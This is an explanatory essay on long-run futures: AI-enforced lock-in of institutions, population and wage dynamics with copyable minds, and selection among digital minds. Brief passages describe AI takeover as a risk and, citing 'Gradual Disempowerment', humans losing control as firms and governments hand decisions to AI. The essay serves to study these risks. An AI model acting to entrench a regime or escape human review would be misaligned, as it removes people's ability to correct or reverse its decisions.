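"AGI and Lock-in" describes its arguments about storing information and defending an AI-run institution as solid, but expresses less confidence about keeping the staff's values fixed. Its most confident claim is that an institution could last for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. Setting aside the risk of meeting aliens, the paper rates it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

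Such an institution could, for example, guarantee elections and let the voters decide the rest. The singleton would then last, but its policies could keep changing.

### How short rule could become long rule

A ruler could build all of this in stages. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

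Whether it works depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling during each stage, however long the stage lasts. After twenty stages, or about ten million years, it has a 12 per cent chance of still being in power. It will almost certainly fall eventually, but it may last far longer than a government with a constant risk of 1 per cent a year. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

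Forethought describes several ways rulers could lower the risk of their regime ending. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A ruler who didn't want to live for ever could design the next generation instead. Most new minds will probably be AIs whose makers can choose their preferences, and a regime would not need to watch its citizens if it knew they would never rebel. People might also alter their own minds, and a religious zealot, for example, could make himself unable to doubt his religion.

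Rulers who could live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to keep power even if they had no ideology, though some might not want to entrench themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AGI could speed up wars and changes of power so much that leaders might have to make society far more stable just to survive for a normal lifetime. Once they had done that, making the stability last much longer might take little extra effort.

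MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly by means other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### How a singleton could still decay

These methods deal with known causes of failure, but there may be others. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to "rot" as they age, and a world government might do the same. But rot would not necessarily end it, since no rival would be ready to take over.

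Factions could form even among copies of one person. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that humans partly want things for themselves, so copies could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A Politburo made up entirely of copies of Stalin might still be divided, since Stalin himself resisted sharing power.

*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, questions whether any oppressive world order could last more than a hundred generations. It argues that evolution would change both rulers and subjects, and that chance inheritance and poorly chosen spouses usually spoil a founder's plans for his dynasty within a few generations. The post makes an exception for AI rulers that don't evolve. A commenter replies that a world government might outpace evolution by using genetic engineering to make people docile.

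AI rulers would have a different weakness, because nine copies of the same judge are likely to share any systematic error. A majority vote protects against random errors, but if a new argument has a 1 per cent chance of convincing one copy of something the founders would have rejected, it might have nearly the same chance of convincing all nine. The less-informed supervisors might notice, but they would have to do so without hearing the whole argument, which might convince them too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are unsure whether hackers could do worldwide damage to such a centralised system.

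Distance is a harder problem. On Earth, one panel of judges could settle every doubtful case. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a governor at one edge who consulted judges at the other would wait about 200,000 years for an answer. Distant colonies would therefore need their own judges. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think each expedition could carry an exact copy of the founders' values and a fixed procedure for settling any differences when colonies met again. Error correction could keep the copies identical, but judges with very different histories might still apply them differently to problems the founders never imagined.

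An institution could avoid most of this by settling only a few nearby solar systems, but it would then have to stop anyone from leaving to settle the rest of the galaxy. Aliens might also end its supremacy, though the three authors think any first contact is probably billions of years away. So a singleton that stays small and deliberately stops changing could have a very low d, but d is much harder to estimate for one that spreads across a galaxy.

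### How a balance of power could freeze

The second premise, that multipolar worlds are unstable, fails if the powers have a strong defensive advantage, because no one could then unite them by force.

Assadi offers the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, as a possible precedent. Farming peoples gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but could not reach the most remote islands until ocean navigation improved. Isolation protected the islanders' way of life, and some of them still live by hunting and gathering. But the sea was a reliable defence only while outsiders couldn't cross it. Forethought notes that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. A defensive advantage would be permanent only if technology stopped changing, or if the advantage came from physical limits that no technology could overcome.

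Star systems might be easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker would have to carry its forces across light years of space while the defender could draw on the power of a whole star. Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. If it does, the first division of space could be permanent. That division could also happen quickly. Forethought estimates that in minutes or hours the Sun produces enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. A race to claim star systems would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. The resulting order might have thousands of owners, or one owner with nearly everything and a few others it could not dislodge.

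Groups whose way of life put them at a disadvantage would have to survive until defence became easy. Assadi suggests that they could compete as hard as anyone in the meantime and return to their own values once they were safe. This might require giving up consumption now for benefits in the far future, and he is unsure whether people would be willing to do that. Even with secure borders, each star system could still have coups and civil wars unless its rulers had found ways to prevent them.

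Cosmic expansion will eventually make it impossible for groups of galaxies to attack one another. Gravity holds the Milky Way and a few dozen nearby galaxies together, but the space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate, and eventually not even light will be able to cross it. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that this will take about 150 billion years, longer than Assadi's tens of billions. If civilisation lasted for five trillion years, 97 per cent of its history would come afterwards. A single institution that controlled a whole group by then would never face outside interference again, though two powers within the same group could still fight each other.

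If a balance of power can become permanent, the two-state model needs a third state. Suppose that each year an unsettled multipolar world has a chance f of becoming a permanent singleton and a chance g of becoming a permanent balance of power. The probability that it ends as a singleton is f/(f + g). If f is 0.1 per cent, this probability is two-thirds when g is 0.05 per cent and one-fifth when g is 0.4 per cent. Nobody knows either rate. Even if the argument that a society will eventually enter some stable state is right, it gives no reason to expect that state to be a singleton.

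## How competition could raise population and lower incomes

In a lasting multipolar world, nobody could limit population everywhere. One power might restrict births or copies within its own borders, but its rivals could keep growing. The political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) gave the classic reason to expect poverty in such conditions. He argued that when workers' incomes rise, more of their children survive, and the larger number of workers eventually brings wages back down.

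### The Malthusian model

Suppose output is Y = A·R^α·N^(1−α), where N is the number of people, R the quantity of land and other natural resources, and A the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of output due to resources, which their owners would collect as rent in a competitive market. Dividing by N gives income per head:

y = A(R/N)^α

(The model leaves out tools and buildings, which makes no difference if they grow in step with the population.)

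When resources are fixed, income per head grows at a − αn, where a is the growth rate of technology, n is the growth rate of population and α is resources' share of income. Better technology raises income per head, and population growth lowers it by leaving less land for each person. If a is 1 per cent and α is 0.3, a share that might suit a farming economy, incomes rise by 0.7 per cent a year when population grows by 1 per cent, stay flat when it grows by 3.3 per cent, and fall by 0.2 per cent when it grows by 4 per cent.

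This formula doesn't imply poverty, because it doesn't specify how fast the population grows. Malthus's argument also assumes that population grows whenever income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. Suppose an invention then makes everyone 10 per cent more productive. Incomes rise by 10 per cent, families raise more children, and each extra 1 per cent of people lowers income per head by about 0.3 per cent. Population growth stops when income is back at subsistence, by which time the population is 37 per cent larger. If technology doubles productivity, the population ends up ten times as large and no richer. In this Malthusian equilibrium, technology determines the size of the population but not its standard of living.

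Slow technological progress does little to raise incomes. If technology improves by 0.02 per cent a year, population growth of only 0.07 per cent a year is enough to stop income per person from rising, and families can sustain that growth on incomes barely above subsistence.

Subsistence income can be well above the minimum for survival. If couples marry late, or a disease kills more people at every level of income, the population needs a higher income to replace itself, so the equilibrium has fewer and richer people. Malthus himself, in the second edition of his essay on population, called the prospects "far from being entirely disheartening".

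### Why the escape might be temporary

For the last two centuries the world economy has grown faster than the world's population, so incomes have risen. This fits the model, because world population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year, well below the 3.3 per cent that would cancel out technological growth of 1 per cent. People also began to have fewer children as they became richer, the opposite of what Malthus assumed.

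Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that this can't be expected to last, because human preferences are in "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and a woman would donate eggs. Hardly anyone does this, because few people have much desire for reproductive success as such. They want sex and enjoy bringing up children, and before contraception those desires were enough to make people reproduce. If technology and society stayed as they are, selection would favour people who wanted many children for their own sake, or who had an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change could produce the same result sooner, if groups that praised large families outgrew the rest.

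Human biology also limits how fast the population can grow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Hanson (1994) points out in *If Uploads Come First* that this could keep people rich for some time even if they all wanted enormous families. If economic growth keeps accelerating, it will soon exceed the fastest rate at which ordinary humans can have babies. Incomes would then have to rise until someone invented artificial wombs, or until raw materials or new ideas began to run out.

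Hanson thinks economic growth will eventually slow to almost nothing. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calculates that even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Once growth has slowed that much, any group that keeps having more than two surviving children per couple will outgrow the economy. Hanson therefore expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence unless "strong central controls prevent it". He calls our era a "dream time", in which people are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce.

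### Why settling space would not be enough

Space offers more resources. If resources grow at rate r, income per head grows at a − α(n − r), so settling space would keep incomes up as long as territory grew as fast as the population.

However, nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years, whose volume is proportional to t³. Bostrom says that resources would increase at a rate of about t², which is consistent with this because the volume added each year is roughly proportional to t². If resources are spread evenly and the civilisation expands at the speed of light, its resources grow by a fraction 3/t each year, which is 1 per cent after 300 years and only 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years.

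A population that grew by 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply by about 10^43, from eight billion people to about 10^53. Their bodies would contain about 10^81 atoms, 100 billion times as many as Hanson counts in the galaxy. Growth of 0.1 per cent a year would only delay this, with the population reaching about the same size in 100,000 years.

This arithmetic shows that exponential growth must end, but something other than poverty could end it. People might stop having more than two children each while they were still rich, or a government might make them stop. The Malthusian conclusion holds only if some people keep multiplying and nobody stops them.

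### What copying would change

With ordinary births, this could take many centuries, but copyable minds could make it happen very quickly. Bostrom suggests that a population of emulations (software models of human brains) might double in days or less, because a copy is an adult from the start. Even if it doubled only once a month, it would grow about 4,100-fold in a year. With α = 0.3, income per head would fall to about a twelfth of its original level. Bostrom notes that if emulations could copy themselves freely, a welfare programme that guaranteed each one a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

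Hanson starts with the labour market. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulation of a contract lawyer can earn $100,000 a year, and that her computer, electricity and interest payments cost $10,000. An investor could lend her the money to make a copy, which would repay the loan out of its earnings. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. The number of copies grows until the wage falls to about $10,000, or to the lowest wage at which she thinks a copy's life would be worth living, if that is higher.

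Hanson observes that the result would be the same even if most emulations refused to do this. A few willing emulations would be enough, provided they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. Professions in which no emulation has trained would be safe for a while, but copies would learn any trade that paid more than their minimum wage plus the cost of training.

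In this argument, wages fall because anyone with enough capital can manufacture workers, and they would fall even if land, energy and materials were plentiful. In the Malthusian model, by contrast, extra people make everyone poorer by crowding a fixed stock of resources. If the cost of running a lawyer later dropped to $1,000, her wage would fall to about that level. Her purchasing power would not necessarily fall, since cheap computing would also make her own needs cheaper.

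Hanson argues that copying could continue until wages fell to subsistence, even though few people today would agree to work for so little. The willing would soon outnumber the unwilling, and investors would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. He doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, though. Those who copied themselves recklessly would be numerous for a time but would lose out to those who invested well. Selection would favour the spending that most increased a lineage's long-run wealth, including training and useful rest, and would eliminate luxuries.

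Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) develops the scenario at book length and predicts that the "vast majority of people will live at the subsistence level" (quoted in Caplan, Econlib, 2016). In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan objects that Hanson relies too much on what typical humans do. He argues that if employers can choose whom to copy, they will choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. This is a good objection to the book's detailed picture of how emulations would live, but it makes low wages more likely, since such workers would presumably accept less.

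The number of independent powers matters because any one of them could start the process. Hanson expects strong opposition to emulations and thinks governments might ban them or restrict copying. But he argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until some country allowed them. Countries that kept the ban would then presumably have to compete with very cheap labour elsewhere. Even a world government might fail to prevent secret copying.

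### Who would stay rich

People who own capital can be very wealthy even when wages are low. Hanson expects emulations to increase total wealth, because land, machines and company shares are worth more when labour is cheap and abundant. Suppose wages fall by 90 per cent and income from capital rises tenfold. Someone who used to get $50,000 from work and $10,000 from investments would now get $105,000, while someone who had only the $50,000 wage would get $5,000. Hanson therefore advises people to diversify their assets in advance, perhaps by selling shares in their future wages. If governments feel they must intervene, he would rather they taxed emulations and compensated the losers than banned copying.

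*Superintelligence 17* summarises a similar argument from Bostrom's 2014 book. If machines can replace human workers cheaply, human wages fall to about the cost of the machines, possibly below what a human needs to live. All income then goes to owners of capital, and people without capital depend on charity or redistribution. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why past automation may be a poor guide to AGI's effect on wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do new ones, but AGI could do the new ones too.

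The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees, because he thinks smart machines will always complement some human workers, and that those who get rich this way will hire others as personal servants and pay them fairly well. He may be right for a long time. *AGI Scenarios*, an economic analysis of automation, describes a model in which wages stay high as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below a certain threshold. Above it, labour is no longer scarce and wages fall steeply to the marginal product of capital, which is the output one more unit of capital would add, even though some tasks still require humans. High wages early in automation would therefore be weak evidence that they will last.

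Capital owners benefit only if capital can produce without workers. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of a third hammer, which is of little use to someone with two hands. If people keep accumulating tools that need human users, each tool earns less, wages rise, and capital's share of income falls. Machines that could use the hammers themselves would remove this limit.

Incomes also depend on how new minds get their first assets. Suppose two emulations each own property that yields $1 million a year, and one makes 999 copies of itself while the other makes none. If they all share the combined income equally, each gets about $2,000 a year. If copies can draw only on their own family's property, each member of the large family gets $1,000 and the other emulation keeps its $1 million. According to the reading guide, Bostrom's book recommends the second rule to avoid population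 growth limited only by resources. That rule would protect those who limit their numbers, but nearly everyone in the example is poor under either rule.

All of this assumes that property rights survive. Caplan doubts they would if emulations had human psychology. Emulations might live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would soon add up. At 1,000 times human speed, for instance, 40 generations of 25 years would pass in one calendar year. If each generation had a 1 per cent risk of conflict, the chance of a conflict within that year would be about a third. Hanson thinks revolts are rare among groups that live and trade together, so he wants emulations to be full members of society and warns against treating them as property. The prediction that humans will be rich depends much more on these political questions than the prediction that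 wages will fall does.

### The evidence so far

Incomes before the industrial revolution fit the Malthusian model well over very long periods. If income per head had grown by just 0.1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would have risen about 20,000-fold. That can't have happened, because nobody could have survived on 1/20,000 of an eighteenth-century peasant's income. Over the same period, the population grew from a few million to about a billion. Total output must therefore have grown enormously, and nearly all the gain went to supporting more people.

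Shorter periods are harder to interpret. With α = 0.3, a plague that killed a third of the population would raise income per head by about 13 per cent, and the gain would disappear as the population recovered. Commenters on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, argue about whether medieval Europe behaved like this. One cites estimates by Greg Clark and earlier economic historians that English wages peaked around 1450, a century after the Black Death. But Tuscany did not regain its 1350 population until 1850. Another commenter says that land was plentiful and labour scarce for most of the Middle Ages, and that living standards rose between about 1000 and 1300 even though the population roughly doubled.

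The commenters rely on second-hand figures, and war, disease and climate were also changing. Still, if recovery from a shock could take centuries, the model is a poor guide to the next few generations, even if it is right about the next few thousand years.

#### Do high-fertility groups take over?

Selection can raise fertility only if children tend to inherit their parents' fertility, through genes or upbringing. Bostrom cites studies that found a genetic influence on how many children people have. He also reports that Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and that women with a university education had 35 per cent lower fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. These figures don't show how much of those group differences passes to the next generation.

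The usual example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards large families as a blessing from God. The average Hutterite woman had nine children, and Bostrom (2009) adds that the sect grew even though many members left. Even a small group of this kind can become the majority. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that grows by 2 per cent a year after losses, and the rest of the population stays constant, this will take about 465 years.

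Such a group may not still have large families by then. Bostrom's sources on the Hutterites date from 1953 and 1985, so they can't show whether the pattern has continued. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter points to the Amish, who have grown exponentially for decades and keep most of their children in the community. Another expects more people to leave as a group grows, spreads out and loses its personal hold over members. The same commenter notes that fertility fell heavily after industrialisation, although selection should have favoured having more children when resources were abundant. Culture evidently outweighed any inherited tendency to have more children.

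The present trend runs against Malthus. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) says that world population will probably peak later this century and then begin to fall. It assumes by default that the decline will continue until something stops it.

A few centuries of low fertility would not refute Hanson or Bostrom, who are talking about the very long run. But their argument about ordinary humans requires the world to stay similar long enough for the same traits to remain an advantage. Bostrom says that Malthus would eventually be proved right if present conditions were "magically frozen", but they won't be. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the world was changing too fast for Darwinian evolution to catch up. The case for a Malthusian future is therefore much stronger if minds can be copied, because selection could then act within years.

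### Dai's list of alternatives

Dai's post replies to Hanson's essays and lists six ways average living standards might stay well above subsistence. Hanson answered several of them in the comments. Dai also warns more generally that before calling an outcome inevitable, one should ask whether every alternative really is improbable and whether one has thought of them all. If six independent alternatives each had a 15 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them happened would be 62 per cent.

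The simplest alternative is a singleton that limits population throughout its domain. Hanson's prediction makes an exception for strong central controls, so he and Dai agree that this could work. Limiting population might require constant effort, because people would evolve around any fixed method of control. One commenter compares the problem to cancer. The cells of a healthy body could keep dividing until they ran out of food, but chemical signals restrain them and the immune system kills most of those that don't respond. A world authority might likewise add new controls faster than high-fertility traits could spread.

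Strong security is the main alternative for a multipolar world. If nations or smaller communities could defend themselves and keep out immigrants, each could limit its own population and stay rich. Hanson replies that this would protect incomes in those places but not the world's median income, because populations elsewhere could keep growing. The world median would stay high only if most people lived in places that limited their populations, and strong security would make such limits possible without giving anyone a reason to adopt them.

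#### Median or average?

Dai's post is about average income, whereas Hanson says his predictions are mostly about the median, the income of the person in the middle. The two could differ greatly. In an example from the discussion, one individual has half of the world's income and everyone else lives at subsistence. The average is then twice subsistence, but the median is at subsistence. If the individual had 99 per cent, the average would be 100 times subsistence and the median would not change.

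Hanson said he preferred the median because theory makes clearer predictions about it. Dai considered this a poor reason to switch to it if people care about the average. Someone with half the world's income could, for instance, preserve a great deal of wild nature, which Hanson expected to disappear. But the median clearly better describes how most beings would live. By Hanson's estimate, the median income today is 5 to 10 times subsistence, and the average is about 20 times.

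#### Machines, growth, memes and disasters

Dai also suggests that military competition might restrain population. He argues that a powerful nation needs a balance of people and machines, and that one that spends too much on raising people will fall behind. Hanson told him to learn more about economic growth theory but didn't explain what was wrong with the argument. Dai's argument seems sound as long as extra machines add more to a nation's power than extra people do. With digital minds, the distinction between people and machines may disappear, because a machine can itself be a worker. Competition would then limit the number of minds only if the most useful machines had no minds. Another participant, taking up a scenario of Shulman's, suggests that specialised AI systems we would not consider sentient might do most of the work.

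Growth might also continue without limit. Nobody fully understands physics or what makes things valuable, and Hanson had once written that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. He replied that he couldn't prove a limit exists but could estimate one from present-day physics. Some participants wondered whether civilisation could create new universes and expand into them. Hanson said this would help only if enough people could enter each one.

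Dai's fifth possibility is that memes, ideas and habits that spread from person to person, might lead people to spend their resources on spreading them instead of on having children. Hanson objects that having children may be a good way to spread a meme. Other commenters suggest entertainment so absorbing that most people never get round to having children, or birth control that everyone has unless they choose to turn it off. The usual reply is that the descendants of those who still had children would eventually make up the population. Dai then asks whether altruists could keep inventing new distractions faster than evolution could respond. That might work on humans, but it seems much harder with emulations, since a few willing ones are enough to fill the labour market.

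Finally, disease, war or natural disasters might regularly reduce the population. This could keep the survivors' incomes high, just as a higher death rate raises the equilibrium income in the Malthusian model. But as one commenter notes, much of the population still wouldn't survive to reproduce, which is what people find most objectionable about Malthus's picture. Another thinks that the prospect of a tenfold fall in living standards could cause wars of extermination. Nations that limited their own populations might then force the same limits on their neighbours, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

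### Are larger populations poorer at all?

The Malthusian model accounts for the resources people use but not for their ideas, which can benefit everyone without using more resources. Eden and Kuruc compare the two effects by asking whether a world would be richer or poorer per person if its population settled at a slightly higher level.

In their model, new ideas increase with the number of people but become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and some knowledge is always being lost. When the population is constant, technology therefore settles at a level A proportional to N^(λ/β). Here λ measures how much more innovation a larger population produces at any one time, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Resources are fixed, as in the Malthusian model, and their share of income is φ. If capital per worker doesn't change, a 1 per cent larger population changes long-run income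 per head by

λ/β − φ per cent.

Economists' estimates of λ/β for the United States range from 0.2 to 0.5, and some methods give higher values. The share of world income that goes to natural resources, including farmland, timber, minerals and fossil fuels, is about 0.03. If λ/β is 0.3, the innovation effect is ten times as large as the resource effect, and a world with 10 per cent more people would end up about 2.6 per cent richer per head.

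Eden and Kuruc find no upward trend in natural resources' share of income over the last half-century, although the world's population doubled and the use of labour and capital grew much faster than the use of land, fresh water or timber. This suggests that people can substitute other things for natural resources fairly easily. Greater scarcity might still raise the share, but halving resource use relative to labour and capital would raise it to 30 per cent only if substitution were far harder than the historical data imply. The result also holds if technological progress improves only labour and capital.

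The low resource share also raises the rate of population growth needed for a Malthusian fall in incomes. With α = 0.03 instead of 0.3, and technology growing at 1 per cent a year, population would have to grow by more than 33 per cent a year before incomes fell. No human population can grow that fast, but emulations would exceed that rate if their number doubled every two years.

Eden and Kuruc don't claim that their result holds for populations far outside historical experience, and it would probably fail for the futures that Hanson and Bostrom describe. Hanson expects almost everything worth knowing to have been discovered by then, in which case extra people would no longer improve technology and only the resource effect would remain. The size of that effect would depend on how hard resources were to replace in an extremely crowded world. A population ten billion times as large would have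 half the income per head if α stayed at 0.03, but a thousandth if α were 0.3.

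## How competition could change minds, values and the use of resources

Falling incomes would limit what the inhabitants of a multipolar world could buy. Competition could also change what they are like, what they want, and how they use their resources, through natural selection. Natural selection works on anything that copies itself, if the copies inherit differences and some of those differences lead to more copies.

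### Selection among minds that can copy themselves

A child inherits half of each parent's genes but none of what either parent has learned, and may grow up to reject their beliefs. A copy of a digital mind would have all the original's skills, habits and aims, unless someone edited it before starting it. New variants would therefore come from deliberate design as well as accident, and a successful one could spread as fast as people could build computers to run it.

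The variants that got the most hardware would spread, whether by earning it, persuading others to give it up or stealing it. Traits that didn't help would tend to disappear, which Assadi compares to whales' ancestors losing their feet.

Selection would be harshest when incomes were near subsistence. Suppose that a mind costs $95 a month to run and can earn $100 if it works all the time. It has $5 a month left over for making copies. A similar mind that spends 5 per cent of its time playing music earns $95, which covers its costs but pays for no copies at all. If full-time work earned $200 instead, the musician would have $95 left over against its rival's $105, and would multiply nearly as fast. (Music that made the mind work better would of course survive in either case.)

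The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the process with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to replicate, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because the strands that copied themselves fastest had taken over. According to the essay, much of human nature survives only because we can't yet remove it, and people who did remove it would outcompete the rest.

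The comparison is loose because Spiegelman's RNA only had to replicate, while minds in an economy have to do difficult work. Selection would presumably preserve a great deal of intelligence, but it might not preserve much else that people value.

### Farming as a precedent

Competition may already have changed human life in a way that hardly anyone wanted. Farming supported more people on the same land, so farming communities tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers had poor health.

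An unhealthier way of life could displace a healthier one if it supported more people. Suppose farming fed ten people on land where foraging had fed one, and illness made each farmer half as good a fighter. The farmers would still have five times the foragers' strength. A band that foresaw the outcome could refuse to farm, but it would then lose its land to neighbours who farmed. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it.

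He offers this only as a plausible interpretation of the archaeological and genetic evidence. The example is also less gloomy than it first looks, because farming eventually made industry possible, and most people now live better than early farmers or foragers did. An evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, one that almost no one would have chosen, isn't necessarily bad.

Modern countries often seem free to ignore competition. Many regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they have survived the economic cost. Assadi thinks this freedom might not last. It depends partly on the wealth of our era, which Hanson calls the dream time, and partly on technology changing so quickly that no practice stays advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. If technological progress stopped, the most competitive practices would have unlimited time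 to take over, and no later invention would displace them.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

Bostrom describes, without predicting either, two ways in which selection among digital minds could go badly wrong. He is arguing against the belief that evolution will continue to produce good things because it has already produced consciousness, language and reason. One problem with this belief is that only survivors can consider it. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the other planets and would look back on a long record of success.

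In the first scenario, people copy their minds onto computers and make many duplicates. Neuroscientists gradually learn to isolate parts of these minds, called modules, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they work with more partners. A mind that needs to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own. Later it rents a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and make its decisions.

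Minds that do these things themselves instead of outsourcing them may enjoy the work, but they are less efficient, and over time minds that outsource replace them. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and huge assemblies of modules, with no whole minds left.

Bostrom acknowledges that this might not work if, for example, a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module and both have to fit a particular executive. The most efficient unit might then be about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. Human minds may be the best design only for neurons inside a skull. Designers who could copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them might find that something very different worked better.

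Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on whether the assemblies are conscious. Bostrom has no objection to silicon as such. He points out that we already live among complex entities, such as corporations, that most people think have no experiences, and we close them down without guilt when they stop being useful. A civilisation made up entirely of such entities, which he calls "an uninhabited society", could be very rich and inventive yet contain nobody who benefited.

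Consciousness is therefore more likely to survive competition if it does something that a competitive mind can't do more efficiently without it, and nobody knows whether it does. Consciousness evolved in animals, which suggests that it was useful, or came with something useful, but only under the constraints that animal brains faced.

#### Losing control without losing consciousness

Humans could lose their influence in a similar way while remaining alive and conscious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how competition could cause this without anyone seizing power.

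Suppose two companies use AI to set prices and sign contracts. At one, a manager reviews every decision, which takes a day. The other lets the AI decide in a minute and wins the customers. The first company then drops the reviews as well, or goes out of business. Armies and ministries would face the same pressure from faster rivals abroad. After enough such steps, people may no longer understand the decisions that govern their lives or be able to reverse them, even though nobody has rebelled or broken a rule. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour, taxes or military service also has less reason to care what they think.

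Unlike Bostrom's scenario, this one doesn't require anyone to take a mind apart, and it would be a loss for humans whether or not the machines were conscious. Human owners and voters might keep their formal rights throughout, but they might no longer be able to use them when doing so would put their own company or country at a disadvantage.

### All-Work-And-No-Fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but their lives contain almost nothing worth having. People enjoy friendship, jokes, games, love, food, music and discovery because wanting these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The same desires might be useless to a digital worker. Bostrom imagines that the fittest way of life could be constant, intense and repetitive work, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

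#### Would showing off save art and play?

This picture seems to leave out extravagant displays, which evolution has often produced. Peacocks have huge tails, and even our Stone Age ancestors did plenty that had no practical use. The standard explanation is that such displays are signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry such a tail, so peahens do well to prefer it. A person who throws lavish parties or writes good poetry may similarly be advertising wealth or intelligence. If advanced minds also needed to advertise their hidden qualities, play, art and perhaps even consciousness could remain competitive.

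Bostrom can't rule this out but gives several reasons to doubt it. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which digital minds that reproduced by copying wouldn't need. They might also have ways of proving their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan today looks at account statements and largely ignores the customer's watch. Similarly, a future auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. The certificate would be as hard to fake as a peacock's tail, but an honest mind could get one using far fewer resources.

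Even if costly displays survived, they might have no value beyond what they signal. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth in potlatch ceremonies. Gang violence and military bravado can also be signals. Bostrom leaves open whether future signals would be valuable in themselves.

The point about auditing seems the strongest of these. An employer could test a digital mind's creativity or loyalty by running a copy of it on a trial project, which is impossible with a human applicant. Signalling might still matter between powers that refused to let each other inspect their minds, but those signals would probably concern military strength more often than artistic taste.

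#### Replacement and dilution

Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their enjoyment of life "eudaemonic agents", and he distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. Rivals might take their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep all their resources, and even remain as numerous as before, while the rest of the world outgrew them.

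Dilution can reduce a group's share of wealth to almost nothing. If eudaemonic agents start with half of all wealth and keep the amount constant, while everyone else's grows by 1 per cent a year, they will have about 0.005 per cent of the total after a thousand years. None of them need be worse off than at the start, but Bostrom considers this a disaster because the others would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. That judgement depends on how much one cares about lives that never begin. Someone who cares only about those who already exist could find dilution acceptable, but not replacement.

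He adds that eudaemonic agents can benefit from minds without consciousness. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might increase total resources so much that the eudaemonic agents had more than before, even with a smaller share.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Once civilisation starts to spread through space, the groups that claim the most territory may be those that spend the least on anything but expansion. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents an economic model of this competition. In the model, stars and other places with useful resources are "oases" in a nearly empty universe. The first "seed" to reach an unclaimed oasis takes it, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. The colonists choose which kinds of oasis to settle, how long to stay, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how much to spend on toughening each seed for the trip.

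At the frontier, where every oasis is still free, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C·A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony has when it launches its seeds, C is the amount needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. Waiting longer to launch increases R but delays the next generation. If each generation advances a distance x in time T, Hanson shows that selection at the frontier favours the strategy with the highest speed, x/T, among those for which G is at least 1.

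He argues that a frontier where G is greater than 1 can't last. Some colonists there could leave a little earlier, found slightly fewer colonies than their neighbours and still more than replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. The process stops only when anyone who went faster would die out.

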